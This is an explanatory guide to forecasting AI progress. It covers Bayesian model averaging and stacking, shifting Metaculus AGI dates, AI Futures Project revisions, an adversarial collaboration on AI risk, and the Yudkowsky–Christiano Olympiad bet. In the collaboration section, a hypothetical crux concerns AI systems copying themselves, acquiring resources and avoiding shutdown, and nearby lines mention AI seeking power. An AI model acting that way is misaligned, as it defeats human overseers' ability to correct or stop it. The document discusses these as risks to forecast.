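| Missing-ingredient | 0.2239 | 0.1 | 0.054 |

The starting probabilities are her previous results (0.27, 0.51 and 0.22) with more decimal places, so that rounding doesn't distort the last column. The missing-ingredient theory loses three-quarters of its probability because a pass was four times as likely under the many-skills theory, and seven times as likely under the single-ability theory, as it was under the missing-ingredient theory. If the model had failed, the missing-ingredient theory would have risen to about 0.34 and the single-ability theory fallen to about 0.14.

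Afterwards, a friend who favours the missing-ingredient theory says the puzzles were never a good test, so the chance of a pass under his theory should have been 0.5. With that figure, the theory's probability would have stayed at 0.22. He may be right about the puzzles, but he saw the design before the model tried them and didn't object, so the forecaster keeps her original estimate of 0.1.

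## Turn beliefs about theories into a forecast

The forecaster has used the year's evidence to update her probabilities for the three theories. To turn these into a prediction, she estimates how likely an event is under each theory. She then averages the estimates, weighting each by her probability for that theory.

A forecaster has two questions about next year. Will the best score rise by at least ten points on a benchmark that developers train for? Will it rise by at least that much on a benchmark in a field that nobody trains for? All figures are illustrative.

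| | Weight before the evidence | Weight after | Trained benchmark | Untrained field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-ability | 0.40 | 0.455 | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| Many-skills | 0.40 | 0.491 | 0.90 | 0.3 |
| Missing-ingredient | 0.20 | 0.054 | 0.80 | 0.1 |
| **Forecast before** | | | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| **Forecast after** | | | 0.92 | 0.43 |

Statisticians call this method *Bayesian model averaging*. For an event F, evidence E and theories T₁, T₂ and so on, the forecast is

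$$P(F \mid E) = \sum_k P(T_k \mid E)\; P(F \mid T_k, E)$$

The missing-ingredient theory lost almost three-quarters of its weight, but the forecast for the trained benchmark rose by only two percentage points. The three theories give similar probabilities for that benchmark, so any average of them must lie between 0.80 and 0.95. They differ more on the untrained field, so that forecast could move further, but the two pieces of evidence moved it in opposite directions. The match between strengths and spending lowered it from 0.39 to 0.34, and the pass on the unfamiliar puzzles then raised it to 0.43.

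E appears twice in the formula because evidence can also change what a theory predicts. The forecaster simplified by keeping her estimates under each theory fixed. A many-skills theorist might see the pass as a sign that skills such as exploring and planning will help in untrained fields too. Raising that theory's figure from 0.3 to 0.4 would add five percentage points to the forecast. A year of broad gains also makes another such year more likely under every theory. Broad progress can therefore raise forecasts considerably while hardly changing anyone's confidence in the theories.

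### When every theory is wrong

Model averaging assumes that one of the theories is true. In *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) call the method flawed when none of the candidate models is true.

Suppose one weather service forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, another forecasts 80% every day, and it rains on 60% of days. Someone who starts by trusting them equally then sees 60 wet days out of 100. The likelihood ratio favours the 80% service by about 6,200 to 1, so model averaging gives nearly all the weight to that service, the less inaccurate of the two, and forecasts about 80%. More data makes this worse, and after 200 days with the same share of rain the ratio is about 39 million to 1.

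*Stacking* instead chooses the weights that would have produced the best predictions from the mixture. Here it would give the 80% service a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.4, and the mixture would correctly forecast 60%. In general, it finds the weights w that maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_k w_k\, p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k), \qquad w_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

The inner sum is the probability that the mixture gave to observation yᵢ when each model Mₖ was fitted to all the other observations. Leaving out yᵢ prevents a model from getting more weight for fitting data already used to train it. The logarithm is one possible scoring rule, but Yao and colleagues allow any *proper* rule, meaning one that gives forecasters the best average score when they report what they believe. After comparing several methods on simulated and real data, they recommend stacking the models' full probability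 distributions.

A stacking weight shows only how useful a model is in the mixture, not the probability that the model is true. The two weather services get weights even though both are wrong.

Stacking also can't reproduce a truth that isn't a weighted mixture of the theories' predictions, such as one that comes from adding two quantities together. Yao and colleagues had acknowledged this limitation, and *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018) repeats it. Suppose one theory predicts a five-point gain from rising general ability and another predicts a five-point gain from targeted training. If both causes operate and their effects add up, the score rises by ten points, but no weighting of the two predictions gives ten.

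The best weights may also differ between questions. *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (2021) develops a version of stacking that lets the weights vary, which would help when a theory predicts well in trained areas and badly elsewhere.

Theories of AI rarely have the long record of numerical predictions that stacking needs. The forecaster can start one, and meanwhile she can restore the 10% reserve for unknown theories. This mostly affects her confident forecasts. If she gave both events even odds under an unknown theory, her forecast for the trained benchmark would fall from 0.92 to 0.88, while her forecast for the untrained field would stay at 0.43.

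An average can also hide a disagreement between the models behind it. Todd (2026) reviews his own forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Early in 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between it and the older, slower trend. He predicted that the best FrontierMath score would reach 32% by the end of 2026. It was already 40% at the end of 2025, and by September 2026 it was 94%.

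A halfway figure can be a reasonable single estimate, but neither trend predicts it. If Todd had written down both paths with a probability for each, the first few results would have shown him which one to favour. He also blames a mistake about scale. Benchmark scores tend to follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so small early gains deserved more attention.

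### When a plain trend is enough

A forecaster doesn't need to choose between theories that give nearly the same answer. For example, to predict next year's score on a benchmark that developers already train for, she could extend the trend in past scores and allow for some variation around it.

People disagree about how far to trust such lines. In a discussion on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, one reader said this style of prediction had a shaky record. Another cited its successes with computer chips, American economic output and solar panels. A third argued that predictions that a trend will stop have done worse than predictions that it will continue, even though every trend ends eventually. These examples are weak evidence because none of the commenters counted cases, and people remember the trends that lasted.

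A trend is also informative only about what it measures. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that someone looking at test scores in 2013 might have predicted speech-recognition scores for 2015 but could not have anticipated that reading comprehension scores would rise sharply after 2016.

A single trend misleads when models are trained more in some areas than in others. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that when results are easy and cheap to check, models can complete software tasks about 20 times as long as they can on METR's tests. The author had expected a factor of four. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, models manage only a third to a half of the length they manage on METR's tests. Tasks that are easy to check are also easy to train for, so many-skills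 theorists would expect models to do better on them, though not necessarily by so much.

Theories also give different forecasts if investment slows. In the contingent world described by Epoch AI, developers have to pay for every percentage point on every benchmark, so broad gains continue only if they keep spending. If a developer's budget halved, a many-skills theorist would expect it to concentrate on a few profitable areas and let others stall, while a single-ability theorist would expect slower progress everywhere. How far spending could fall is a separate economic question. One participant in the Astral Codex Ten discussion thought a crash would delay progress by a year or two, because Google or another rich company would buy its rivals' data centres cheaply. Another replied that investors would stop funding new chip factories, which would hold back computing power for longer. The forecaster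 should assign separate probabilities to these possibilities.

Small differences in growth rate matter more over longer periods. If task lengths double every four months instead of every five, they will be about 23% longer after six months and eight times as long after five years. A long forecast also allows more time for a missing ingredient to hold progress back, or for researchers to find it.

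### Changing one input at a time

The numbers in the running example are invented. A real forecaster's likelihoods are often guesses, so she should routinely change one input, recalculate and see how far the forecasts move.

The forecaster first varies the likelihood her friend disputed, which is the probability of passing the unfamiliar puzzles if the missing-ingredient theory is true. When she raises it from 0.1 to 0.3, that theory's final weight rises from 0.054 to 0.147.

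| Probability of a pass under the missing-ingredient theory | Trained benchmark | Untrained field |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (her original estimate) | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 (her friend's estimate) | 0.90 | 0.37 |

Her forecast for the trained benchmark hardly changes. For the untrained field, it is uncertain whether the year's evidence should raise or lower her forecast. It rises from 0.38 if she uses her own estimate and falls slightly if she uses her friend's. She can fairly report a probability of about 0.4, but she shouldn't claim that the year's results made progress in untrained fields more likely.

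She should vary the estimates under each theory as well as the weights. Changing an estimate moves the forecast by the size of the change times the theory's weight. If she cut the single-ability estimate for the untrained field from 0.6 to 0.4, the forecast would fall by nine percentage points, more than twice as much as it fell when she raised the likelihood to 0.3.

### Why the date for "weakly general AI" moved later

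Forecast dates for AI sometimes move later while test scores rise. In the summer of 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had 1,663 forecasters and a median date of 2 May 2027. By 26 July 2026, the site's list of AGI questions showed about 1,800 forecasters and a median of 23 August 2028. The median had moved almost 16 months later in about a year, during which AI made large gains on benchmarks.

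The passage of time explains much of this. In summer 2025 the forecasters gave a 25% chance to dates before 28 December 2025 and a 75% chance to dates before 9 May 2030. When the December date passed without an announcement, anyone with those beliefs had to move that 25% to later dates. Their new median would be the date by which they had originally given a 62.5% chance, which falls in 2028. More early dates had passed by July 2026, and a rough interpolation puts the median in about 2029. The actual median was earlier, so the year's news may have made forecasters more optimistic about AI even as their date moved later.

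The rules for resolving the question are another possible reason. An older version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, required a single system to do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for conversational programs
- score at least 90% on a test of common-sense language understanding
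- match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics exam, working from images, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system also had to be unified enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question. The forecasting question would resolve when someone demonstrated such a system or its developers credibly stated that one existed. If people disagreed, the question's author and two AI experts would vote.

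Developers have little commercial reason to stage this demonstration. A model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, and outsiders can't check how many. The Loebner condition is also awkward, because Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* resolved as "Ambiguous". In the betting market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025*, one person bet against this happening because the criteria included *Montezuma's Revenge* and required a unified system. Others seem to have found the game less of an obstacle. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) at one point had an estimate of 29 April 2026 for learning it in under half an hour.

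Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives a 90% chance that a suitable system will exist by the end of 2027, and a 50% chance that someone will demonstrate it by then if it does. She should then give a 45% chance that the question will resolve by that date, so her median date falls after 2027 even though she is 90% sure the system will exist by then. If she comes to doubt more that anyone will demonstrate it, her median will move even later.

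Some forecasters may also have decided that AI lacks something important, and newcomers may be more sceptical than the people who were already forecasting. A reader can't use the median alone to tell these reasons apart. The median is a forecast of when the question will resolve, so a reader who wants to know about AI's abilities has to adjust for the question's resolution rules.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

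The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario in 2025, explains its forecast revisions in enough detail for readers to tell the effect of new data from that of changed assumptions. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported that the group had moved its forecast dates later, with its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, giving a date of around 2030. The group moved its dates earlier again over the rest of the year.

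AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revised forecasts of when the "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The changes were partly due to new data, including results for three new models and METR's revised time horizons. These data helped persuade Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

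But he also lowered his requirement for an automated coder. He had thought it would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80% reliability, and he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings in task length. At four months each, they account for about six months, or roughly a third of the change in his date. This estimate is rough because the group's full model doesn't assume a constant doubling time.

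In August the group moved its dates only slightly but changed its methods considerably. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the automated coder in three ways, from time horizons, AI companies' revenue and the speed-up that AI gives programmers. They then combined the results in a weighted mixture, much as the forecaster in the example combined her theories. A simple version of the speed-up method assumes that the gain, U − 1, doubles every d months, where U is how many times faster programmers work with AI:

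$$\text{months until automated coder} = d \log_2 \frac{U_{\text{needed}} - 1}{U_{\text{now}} - 1}$$

The forecast depends much more on the present speed-up from AI than on the speed-up required for an automated coder. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speed-up of 2, a required speed-up of 20, and a doubling time of 5 months, which together give about 21 months, or the spring of 2028. Raising the required speed-up to 32 adds less than four months. But if the present speed-up were only 1.04, which he considers close to the lowest plausible value, the forecast would be about 44 months.

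Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. Their agreement should raise confidence less than agreement among three independent forecasts would, because the same person chose the inputs and all three methods fed into the same larger model. The group acknowledged that its existing views might have influenced those choices.

Two other changes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* affect how readers should compare the dates. The group now forecasts what would happen if AI advanced as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Someone who wants the actual date has to account for the chance of a slowdown, and a comparison with earlier forecasts may mix two definitions. Brendan Halstead also reduced the model's 70% probability of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly to allow for unknown errors. That reduction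 serves much the same purpose as a reserve for unknown theories.

The November revision had a clearer cause. In its report on the acceleration at Anthropic, METR had guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of their model. They now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial slowdown. This milestone is reached when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. Lifland's median for it had been about 2030, according to Zvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

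Most of that change came from data, though the data included METR's guess about causes. The group's use of its model is more doubtful. The group kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, and their median date was February 2027. But a model that gave the observed result less than a 4% chance may be wrong in some basic way, and the few matching simulations may have matched for the wrong reasons. The group looked for the error in its original model but reached no strong conclusion. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, so 2027 doesn't depend on the filtered model alone.

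Zvi agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such a system in 2027 at a little under 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting and said others should have updated months earlier.

Forecasters can legitimately change their assumptions, but they need to label those changes separately from updates based on events. Ajeya Cotra, whose well-known forecast compared AI's computing power with the brain's, said a later revision came mostly from further thought and conversation, not from events. In the Astral Codex Ten discussion, one commenter found it suspicious that her dates had moved in the same direction as the general mood. The reply was that she had relied on the only available study of how fast algorithms improve, and that its figure was much too low. Readers can check that explanation, which they couldn't do if she had only announced a new date.

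### Common errors

**Forecasters can mistakenly move a forecast twice for one result.** A sign of this is that the same model or report is the reason given for several changed inputs. Kokotajlo shortened his doubling time partly because of Claude Opus 4.6, which also led him to lower the required task length. Making both changes is justified only if the second rests on something the time-horizon score didn't already include, such as experience of using the model. The METR report carries a similar risk. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi notes that six weeks earlier, a report on Claude Opus 5.5 had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Anyone who had updated on that estimate should have updated less on METR's.

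Forecasters can mistake faster progress for proof of a theory. The sign of this mistake is that they can't say how much less likely the acceleration would have been under a rival theory. The METR report, for example, is a good reason to bring forward dates for trained tasks, but it gives little reason to change the weights on the three theories.

**It is a mistake to ignore results that a theory failed to predict.** An overall score can hide them. A critic on Second Thoughts noted that the AI Futures Project had estimated real progress at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, even though AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Benchmark scores and data centres had raised the average. A reply pointed out that revenue had since overtaken the prediction, which was relevant, but the research speed-up had still fallen short. Todd handled a miss better. He had given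 a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries. After OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, which mathematicians had yet to validate fully, he called his estimate "woefully off" and named the assumption behind it.

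## Find questions that would move forecasters who disagree

Two forecasters can write down their predictions, read the same results, update correctly and still disagree. They may have started with different priors, or they may disagree about how likely a result was under one of the theories, as the forecaster and her friend did about the unfamiliar puzzles. Going over old results rarely settles this. It is more useful to look for a *crux*, a question whose answer would change someone's belief about a larger question, and to choose one that events or an experiment will answer soon.

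### How much an answer should move one person

The Forecasting Research Institute compares possible cruxes with two measures, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues define in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. *Value of information* is how much a person should expect the answer to a question to change their own belief. *Value of discrimination* is how much they should expect it to change the difference between two people's beliefs.

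In the Institute's example, someone gives a 25% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. This person gives a certain nearer event a 20% chance. Their 25% will fall to 6.2% if the event happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. Weighted by their chances, the two possible new estimates average 25%, as they must.

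The simplest way to score the question is by the average size of the change in belief. There is a 20% chance that the belief would move by 18.8 points and an 80% chance that it would move by 4.7, so the average is 7.5 points. An oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would move the same person by 37.5 points on average, so the question looks about a fifth as good as the oracle.

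Rosenberg and colleagues give a lower figure, and describe questions like this one as at least 5% to 10% as informative as an oracle. A calculation with entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, gives almost the same range:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 0 when someone is certain and 1 when they think the chances are even. At 25% it is 0.811, and after the answer it would average 0.769, so the question removes about 5% of the uncertainty that the oracle would remove. In the Institute's matching example, a sceptic starts at 1% and would move to 3.37% or 0.41%, again with a 20% chance of the higher figure. That question removes about 9% of the sceptic's uncertainty. Measured by percentage points moved, it would look almost half as good as the oracle, even though the sceptic would never go above 3.37%.

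Both measures account for how likely each answer is. People often use "crux" to mean an event that would completely change their mind but that they think is very unlikely. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags". They are worth writing down, but a forecaster who waits for one will probably learn very little.

### How much an answer should narrow a gap

A question that should narrow the gap between two forecasters is usually one on which they expect different answers. Suppose the person at 25% and the sceptic at 1% both gave an event a 20% chance. If it happened, the gap between them would shrink from 24 points to 2.8. If it didn't, the gap would grow to 29.3. Weighted by those chances, the average gap is still 24 points. However much the answer matters to them, the average gap stays the same when two people give an answer the same probability and neither answer would reverse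 their order.

The next example is about theories of AI, and its figures are illustrative. Asha gives the single-ability theory a probability of 70% and the many-skills theory 30%, while Ben gives them 30% and 70%. They agree on how likely a "yes" is under each theory, so only their priors differ. The last column uses the average of their probabilities for a "yes".

| Chance of "yes" under the two theories | Asha and Ben after "yes" | Asha and Ben after "no" | Expected gap (now 40 points) |
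|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 30% | 82% and 46% | 57% and 20% | 37 points |
| 90% and 10% | 95% and 79% | 21% and 5% | 16 points |

The first question is like asking whether a company's strengths follow its spending. The answer would move both forecasters by at least ten points, but most of their disagreement would remain. To get the larger effect, they need something closer to a controlled experiment, such as training a large model only in programming and checking whether its legal reasoning improves by a similar proportion. They would also need to agree beforehand on the wording, the test and what each would conclude from the result.

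### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The Institute tried to find cruxes like these with real people. In its 2022 tournament, the median AI expert had given a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually accurate record in forecasting contests, had given 0.38%. Neither group had persuaded the other, and some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not properly understood the arguments.

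In April and May 2023 the Institute therefore ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would change each of their views. It recruited 11 sceptics and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and the Institute expected them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, suggested many of the concerned participants.

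The median sceptic worked 80 hours over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant worked 31. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, summarised that person's view and looked for cruxes. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and chose four for forecasts that took about an hour.

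The two sides barely converged.

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |
| Average of the sceptics | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Average of the concerned participants | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median forecast rose while their average fell, so they didn't clearly move in either direction. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six gave the public and political response to AI as their reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments had begun to talk about regulation, so those three might have lowered their forecasts just as much from reading the news without taking part.

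Deeper habits of thought probably explain the result better than misunderstanding does, because each group could summarise the other's arguments accurately. The sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived.

### The best crux and some weak ones

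One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, or a group like it, would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics said a real demonstration would worry them more than any theoretical argument. Concerned participants said they would worry less if years of progress passed without one. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer should narrow the gap for the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant from 22.7 points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

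Most of the other good cruxes would move only one side. The concerned group cared most about research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and about AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Both groups also said they would update if their own peers did. That is reasonable if the peers have learned something, but it doesn't help anyone choose what to investigate.

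Progress in many AI capabilities was a weak crux, as were AI's near-term economic effects. The groups' other forecasts help explain why. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. If a catastrophe requires such AI, learning for certain that it was coming would raise the sceptics' forecast of catastrophe from 0.12% to only about 0.13%, and the concerned group's from 20% to about 23%. This calculation is rough, because the medians may come from different people and when such AI arrives may also matter. But it shows how two groups can expect similar capabilities and disagree more than a hundredfold about the danger.

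The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. For a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a median probability of 40% and the sceptics 30%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Questions that resolve by 2030 can't test most of that difference.

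Another pair of opposed groups found that benchmarks were not their crux. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo and other contributors to *AI 2027* wrote a joint statement with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread through society gradually, as earlier technologies did. Both sides thought that most existing benchmarks would probably saturate soon and that AI might still fail at mundane tasks, so another saturated benchmark would not favor either side. They also agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon.

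Participants in the Institute's study disagreed about catastrophe by 2100, but the study didn't ask them about theories of intelligence. A capability result that hardly affects a forecast of catastrophe could still be an excellent crux for Asha and Ben. The study was also small and selected people who disagreed strongly, so it can't show how far people with weaker views would have moved.

In a post about the study, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues suggest that when people disagree a lot, there is probably no single question that would greatly narrow the gap, because otherwise they would already disagree less. This is plausible for facts people can look up, but less convincing for experiments nobody has run yet. Asha and Ben could have stayed 40 points apart for years only because nobody had trained the model they needed to test their views.

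### Two models of progress that predict the same decade

In 2021 two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, tried to find the crux of their disagreement about how suddenly powerful AI would arrive. Christiano expected a gradual change, and predicted that the world economy would double over a four-year period before it first doubled within one year. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

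Christiano mainly argued that a slightly worse AI will come before an incredibly capable one and will already have changed the world a great deal. Yudkowsky replied that a forerunner with 95% of the technology may have almost none of the effect. The Wright brothers' prototypes were not simply slower versions of their aeroplane, and chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain but have made no progress towards reaching the Moon. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for technology, whereas companies work hard to make AI useful, so they should find the intermediate improvements.

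Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky then turned to past cases, including AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero, which Yudkowsky saw as a sudden jump in computer Go. Christiano first estimated that the programs were five or six years ahead of the earlier trend, then raised this to about ten after rechecking the figures. He still didn't move much towards Yudkowsky's view, because few people had put money into Go before and he expected fewer jumps in a large industry. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had picked the unit of playing strength after the fact to make the curve look smooth, until Christiano told him that the graph dated from 2014. Each could use AlphaGo as an example of his own view, so it wasn't a crux for either of them.

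Christiano kept asking for a prediction about the next few years, and complained that Yudkowsky didn't seem to have any in which AI looked different from other technologies. Yudkowsky later said he had offered several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including $10 trillion spent on training one model and ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year. Christiano didn't expect those either. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* said the worlds the two men predicted "look the same until you are dead". Christiano was willing to bet on fast economic growth, but Yudkowsky could have collected only when the end of the world was close.

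### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found one question they answered differently: whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest of six problems for school students. Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, under the contest's time limits and with a system built before the contest. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", and Christiano later treated this as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he defined in advance as usually the sixth.

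An onlooker who trusted the two men equally could work out in advance what each result would be worth.

| Result | Probability for Yudkowsky | Probability for Christiano | Likelihood ratio | Onlooker's trust in Yudkowsky, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 0.16 | 0.08 | 2 in Yudkowsky's favour | 67% |
| No gold | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1.1 in Christiano's favour | 48% |

Christiano measured this evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. An AI winning gold would be one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky's view, and no AI winning gold would be about an eighth of a bit for Christiano's. By the entropy measure, the question was expected to provide only about 1% as much information as being told whose model was right, because both of them thought an AI was unlikely to win gold.

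The gold medal result should have mattered a little more to Christiano's own forecast on a different question, whether transformative AI would arrive by 2040. He said a gold medal might raise his probability from 25% to 40%. To be consistent, he would have had to lower it to about 23.7% if there was no gold, so he should have expected to move by 2.4 percentage points on average.

Some people thought even a factor of two was too large. One commenter would have changed the two men's relative weight by only about 5% after a Yudkowsky win, since neither seemed to have spent much effort on the question. Christiano largely accepted this and moved his remark about doubling Yudkowsky's weight into a footnote. He had also changed his own forecast a good deal within a week just by looking at old Olympiad problems and medal thresholds, without any new evidence about AI.

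### How the bet came out

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), the Olympiad's president confirmed Google's score, while OpenAI used three former medallists as graders. Yudkowsky therefore won on the medal. Neither model solved the sixth problem, so the event to which Christiano had given 4% didn't happen.

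The bet's wording could have caused a dispute, because Yudkowsky had once spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, which might have covered a system built after the contest. On the page of the betting market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano proposed to judge the bet on systems built before the 2025 contest, and said he would have put the probability at about 10% if attempts were allowed until December. He also ruled out partial credit and reporting the best of a hundred separate attempts. Nobody needed the looser version. The market resolved to "yes", and a commenter on the original post reports that Christiano confirmed the result.

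Luck also played a part. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used a well-known coach's difficulty ratings, which run up to about 50. The five problems that the models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. The year before, Google's AlphaProof had already solved a problem rated 40. Contests normally have two hard problems, and if this one had, both companies might have missed gold with the same models. Epoch AI still saw progress in reliability, because the models wrote five complete proofs with one submission each.

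The result is some evidence about the two men's expectations for AI in mathematics, but very little about the three theories of AI. Christiano said beforehand that he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, and that he didn't think the question bore much on "deep facts about intelligence". He had been most worried about losing to a traditional theorem prover in a year when the threshold for gold was low. Under the terms, a program that could only do Olympiad mathematics would have counted as much as a general model, although those two winners would have meant opposite things for Asha and Ben.

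OpenAI said its winning model was a general reasoner, trained with new general-purpose methods and not specially for the Olympiad. If so, its training is better evidence for the single-ability theory than its medal is. But OpenAI published few details, and Google said it had given its own model extra mathematical training, a collection of good solutions and some hints about Olympiad problems. To test the theories, forecasters would have needed to bet on the method as well as the score. For example, they could have bet on whether a model could win gold with no more mathematics in its training than an earlier model that had failed.

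### How much trust a good short-range record earns

In the Institute's 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected an AI to first win Olympiad gold in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025, earlier than either group expected but closer to the experts' date. A series of median public predictions quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* also started too late, at 2043 in July 2021, but moved to 2029 a year later and to 2026 by July 2024.

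The experts deserve more trust than before about the pace of AI in mathematics, and perhaps slightly more about the pace of AI in general. This doesn't mean their 3% chance of extinction must also be closer to the truth than the superforecasters' 0.38%. Participants in the later study disagreed about when AI will far exceed people in every relevant area, how often AI systems will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. A forecast about school mathematics tests part of the first disagreement and none of the other three.

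Several near-term successes are also weaker evidence than they appear, because bets on benchmarks can overlap, as the twelve rising scores did. A forecaster who expects fast progress will tend to win or lose all of them together, depending on how fast progress is that year. Christiano wanted a larger set of bets because a single result changes beliefs only a little, and the set would have been most useful if it had covered different parts of the disagreement.

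Forecasts from the Institute's panel of AI experts show that near-term and long-term expectations can be only loosely connected. In 2026 the Institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Yet *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave median dates for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming that it arrives before 2100. The survey's definition of AGI was demanding, requiring AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An expert who thinks benchmarks measure only a small part of that work can underestimate benchmark progress and keep a distant date without contradiction. That expert should still name something that could be observed well before 2050 and would show that the date is too late.

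There is little direct evidence on the accuracy of long-range forecasts. Most research on forecasting by judgement covers political questions that resolve within two years. In one large project, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a study by Philip Tetlock and others in which experts still beat simple extrapolation on some types of question over 25 years, though they were much less accurate than they were over two years or less. Forecasts for 2100 look about three times as far ahead as the 25-year forecasts in that study. Most of the questions from the adversarial collaboration will resolve in 2030, and the Institute has not settled how much to trust the side that does better on them about the rest of the century.
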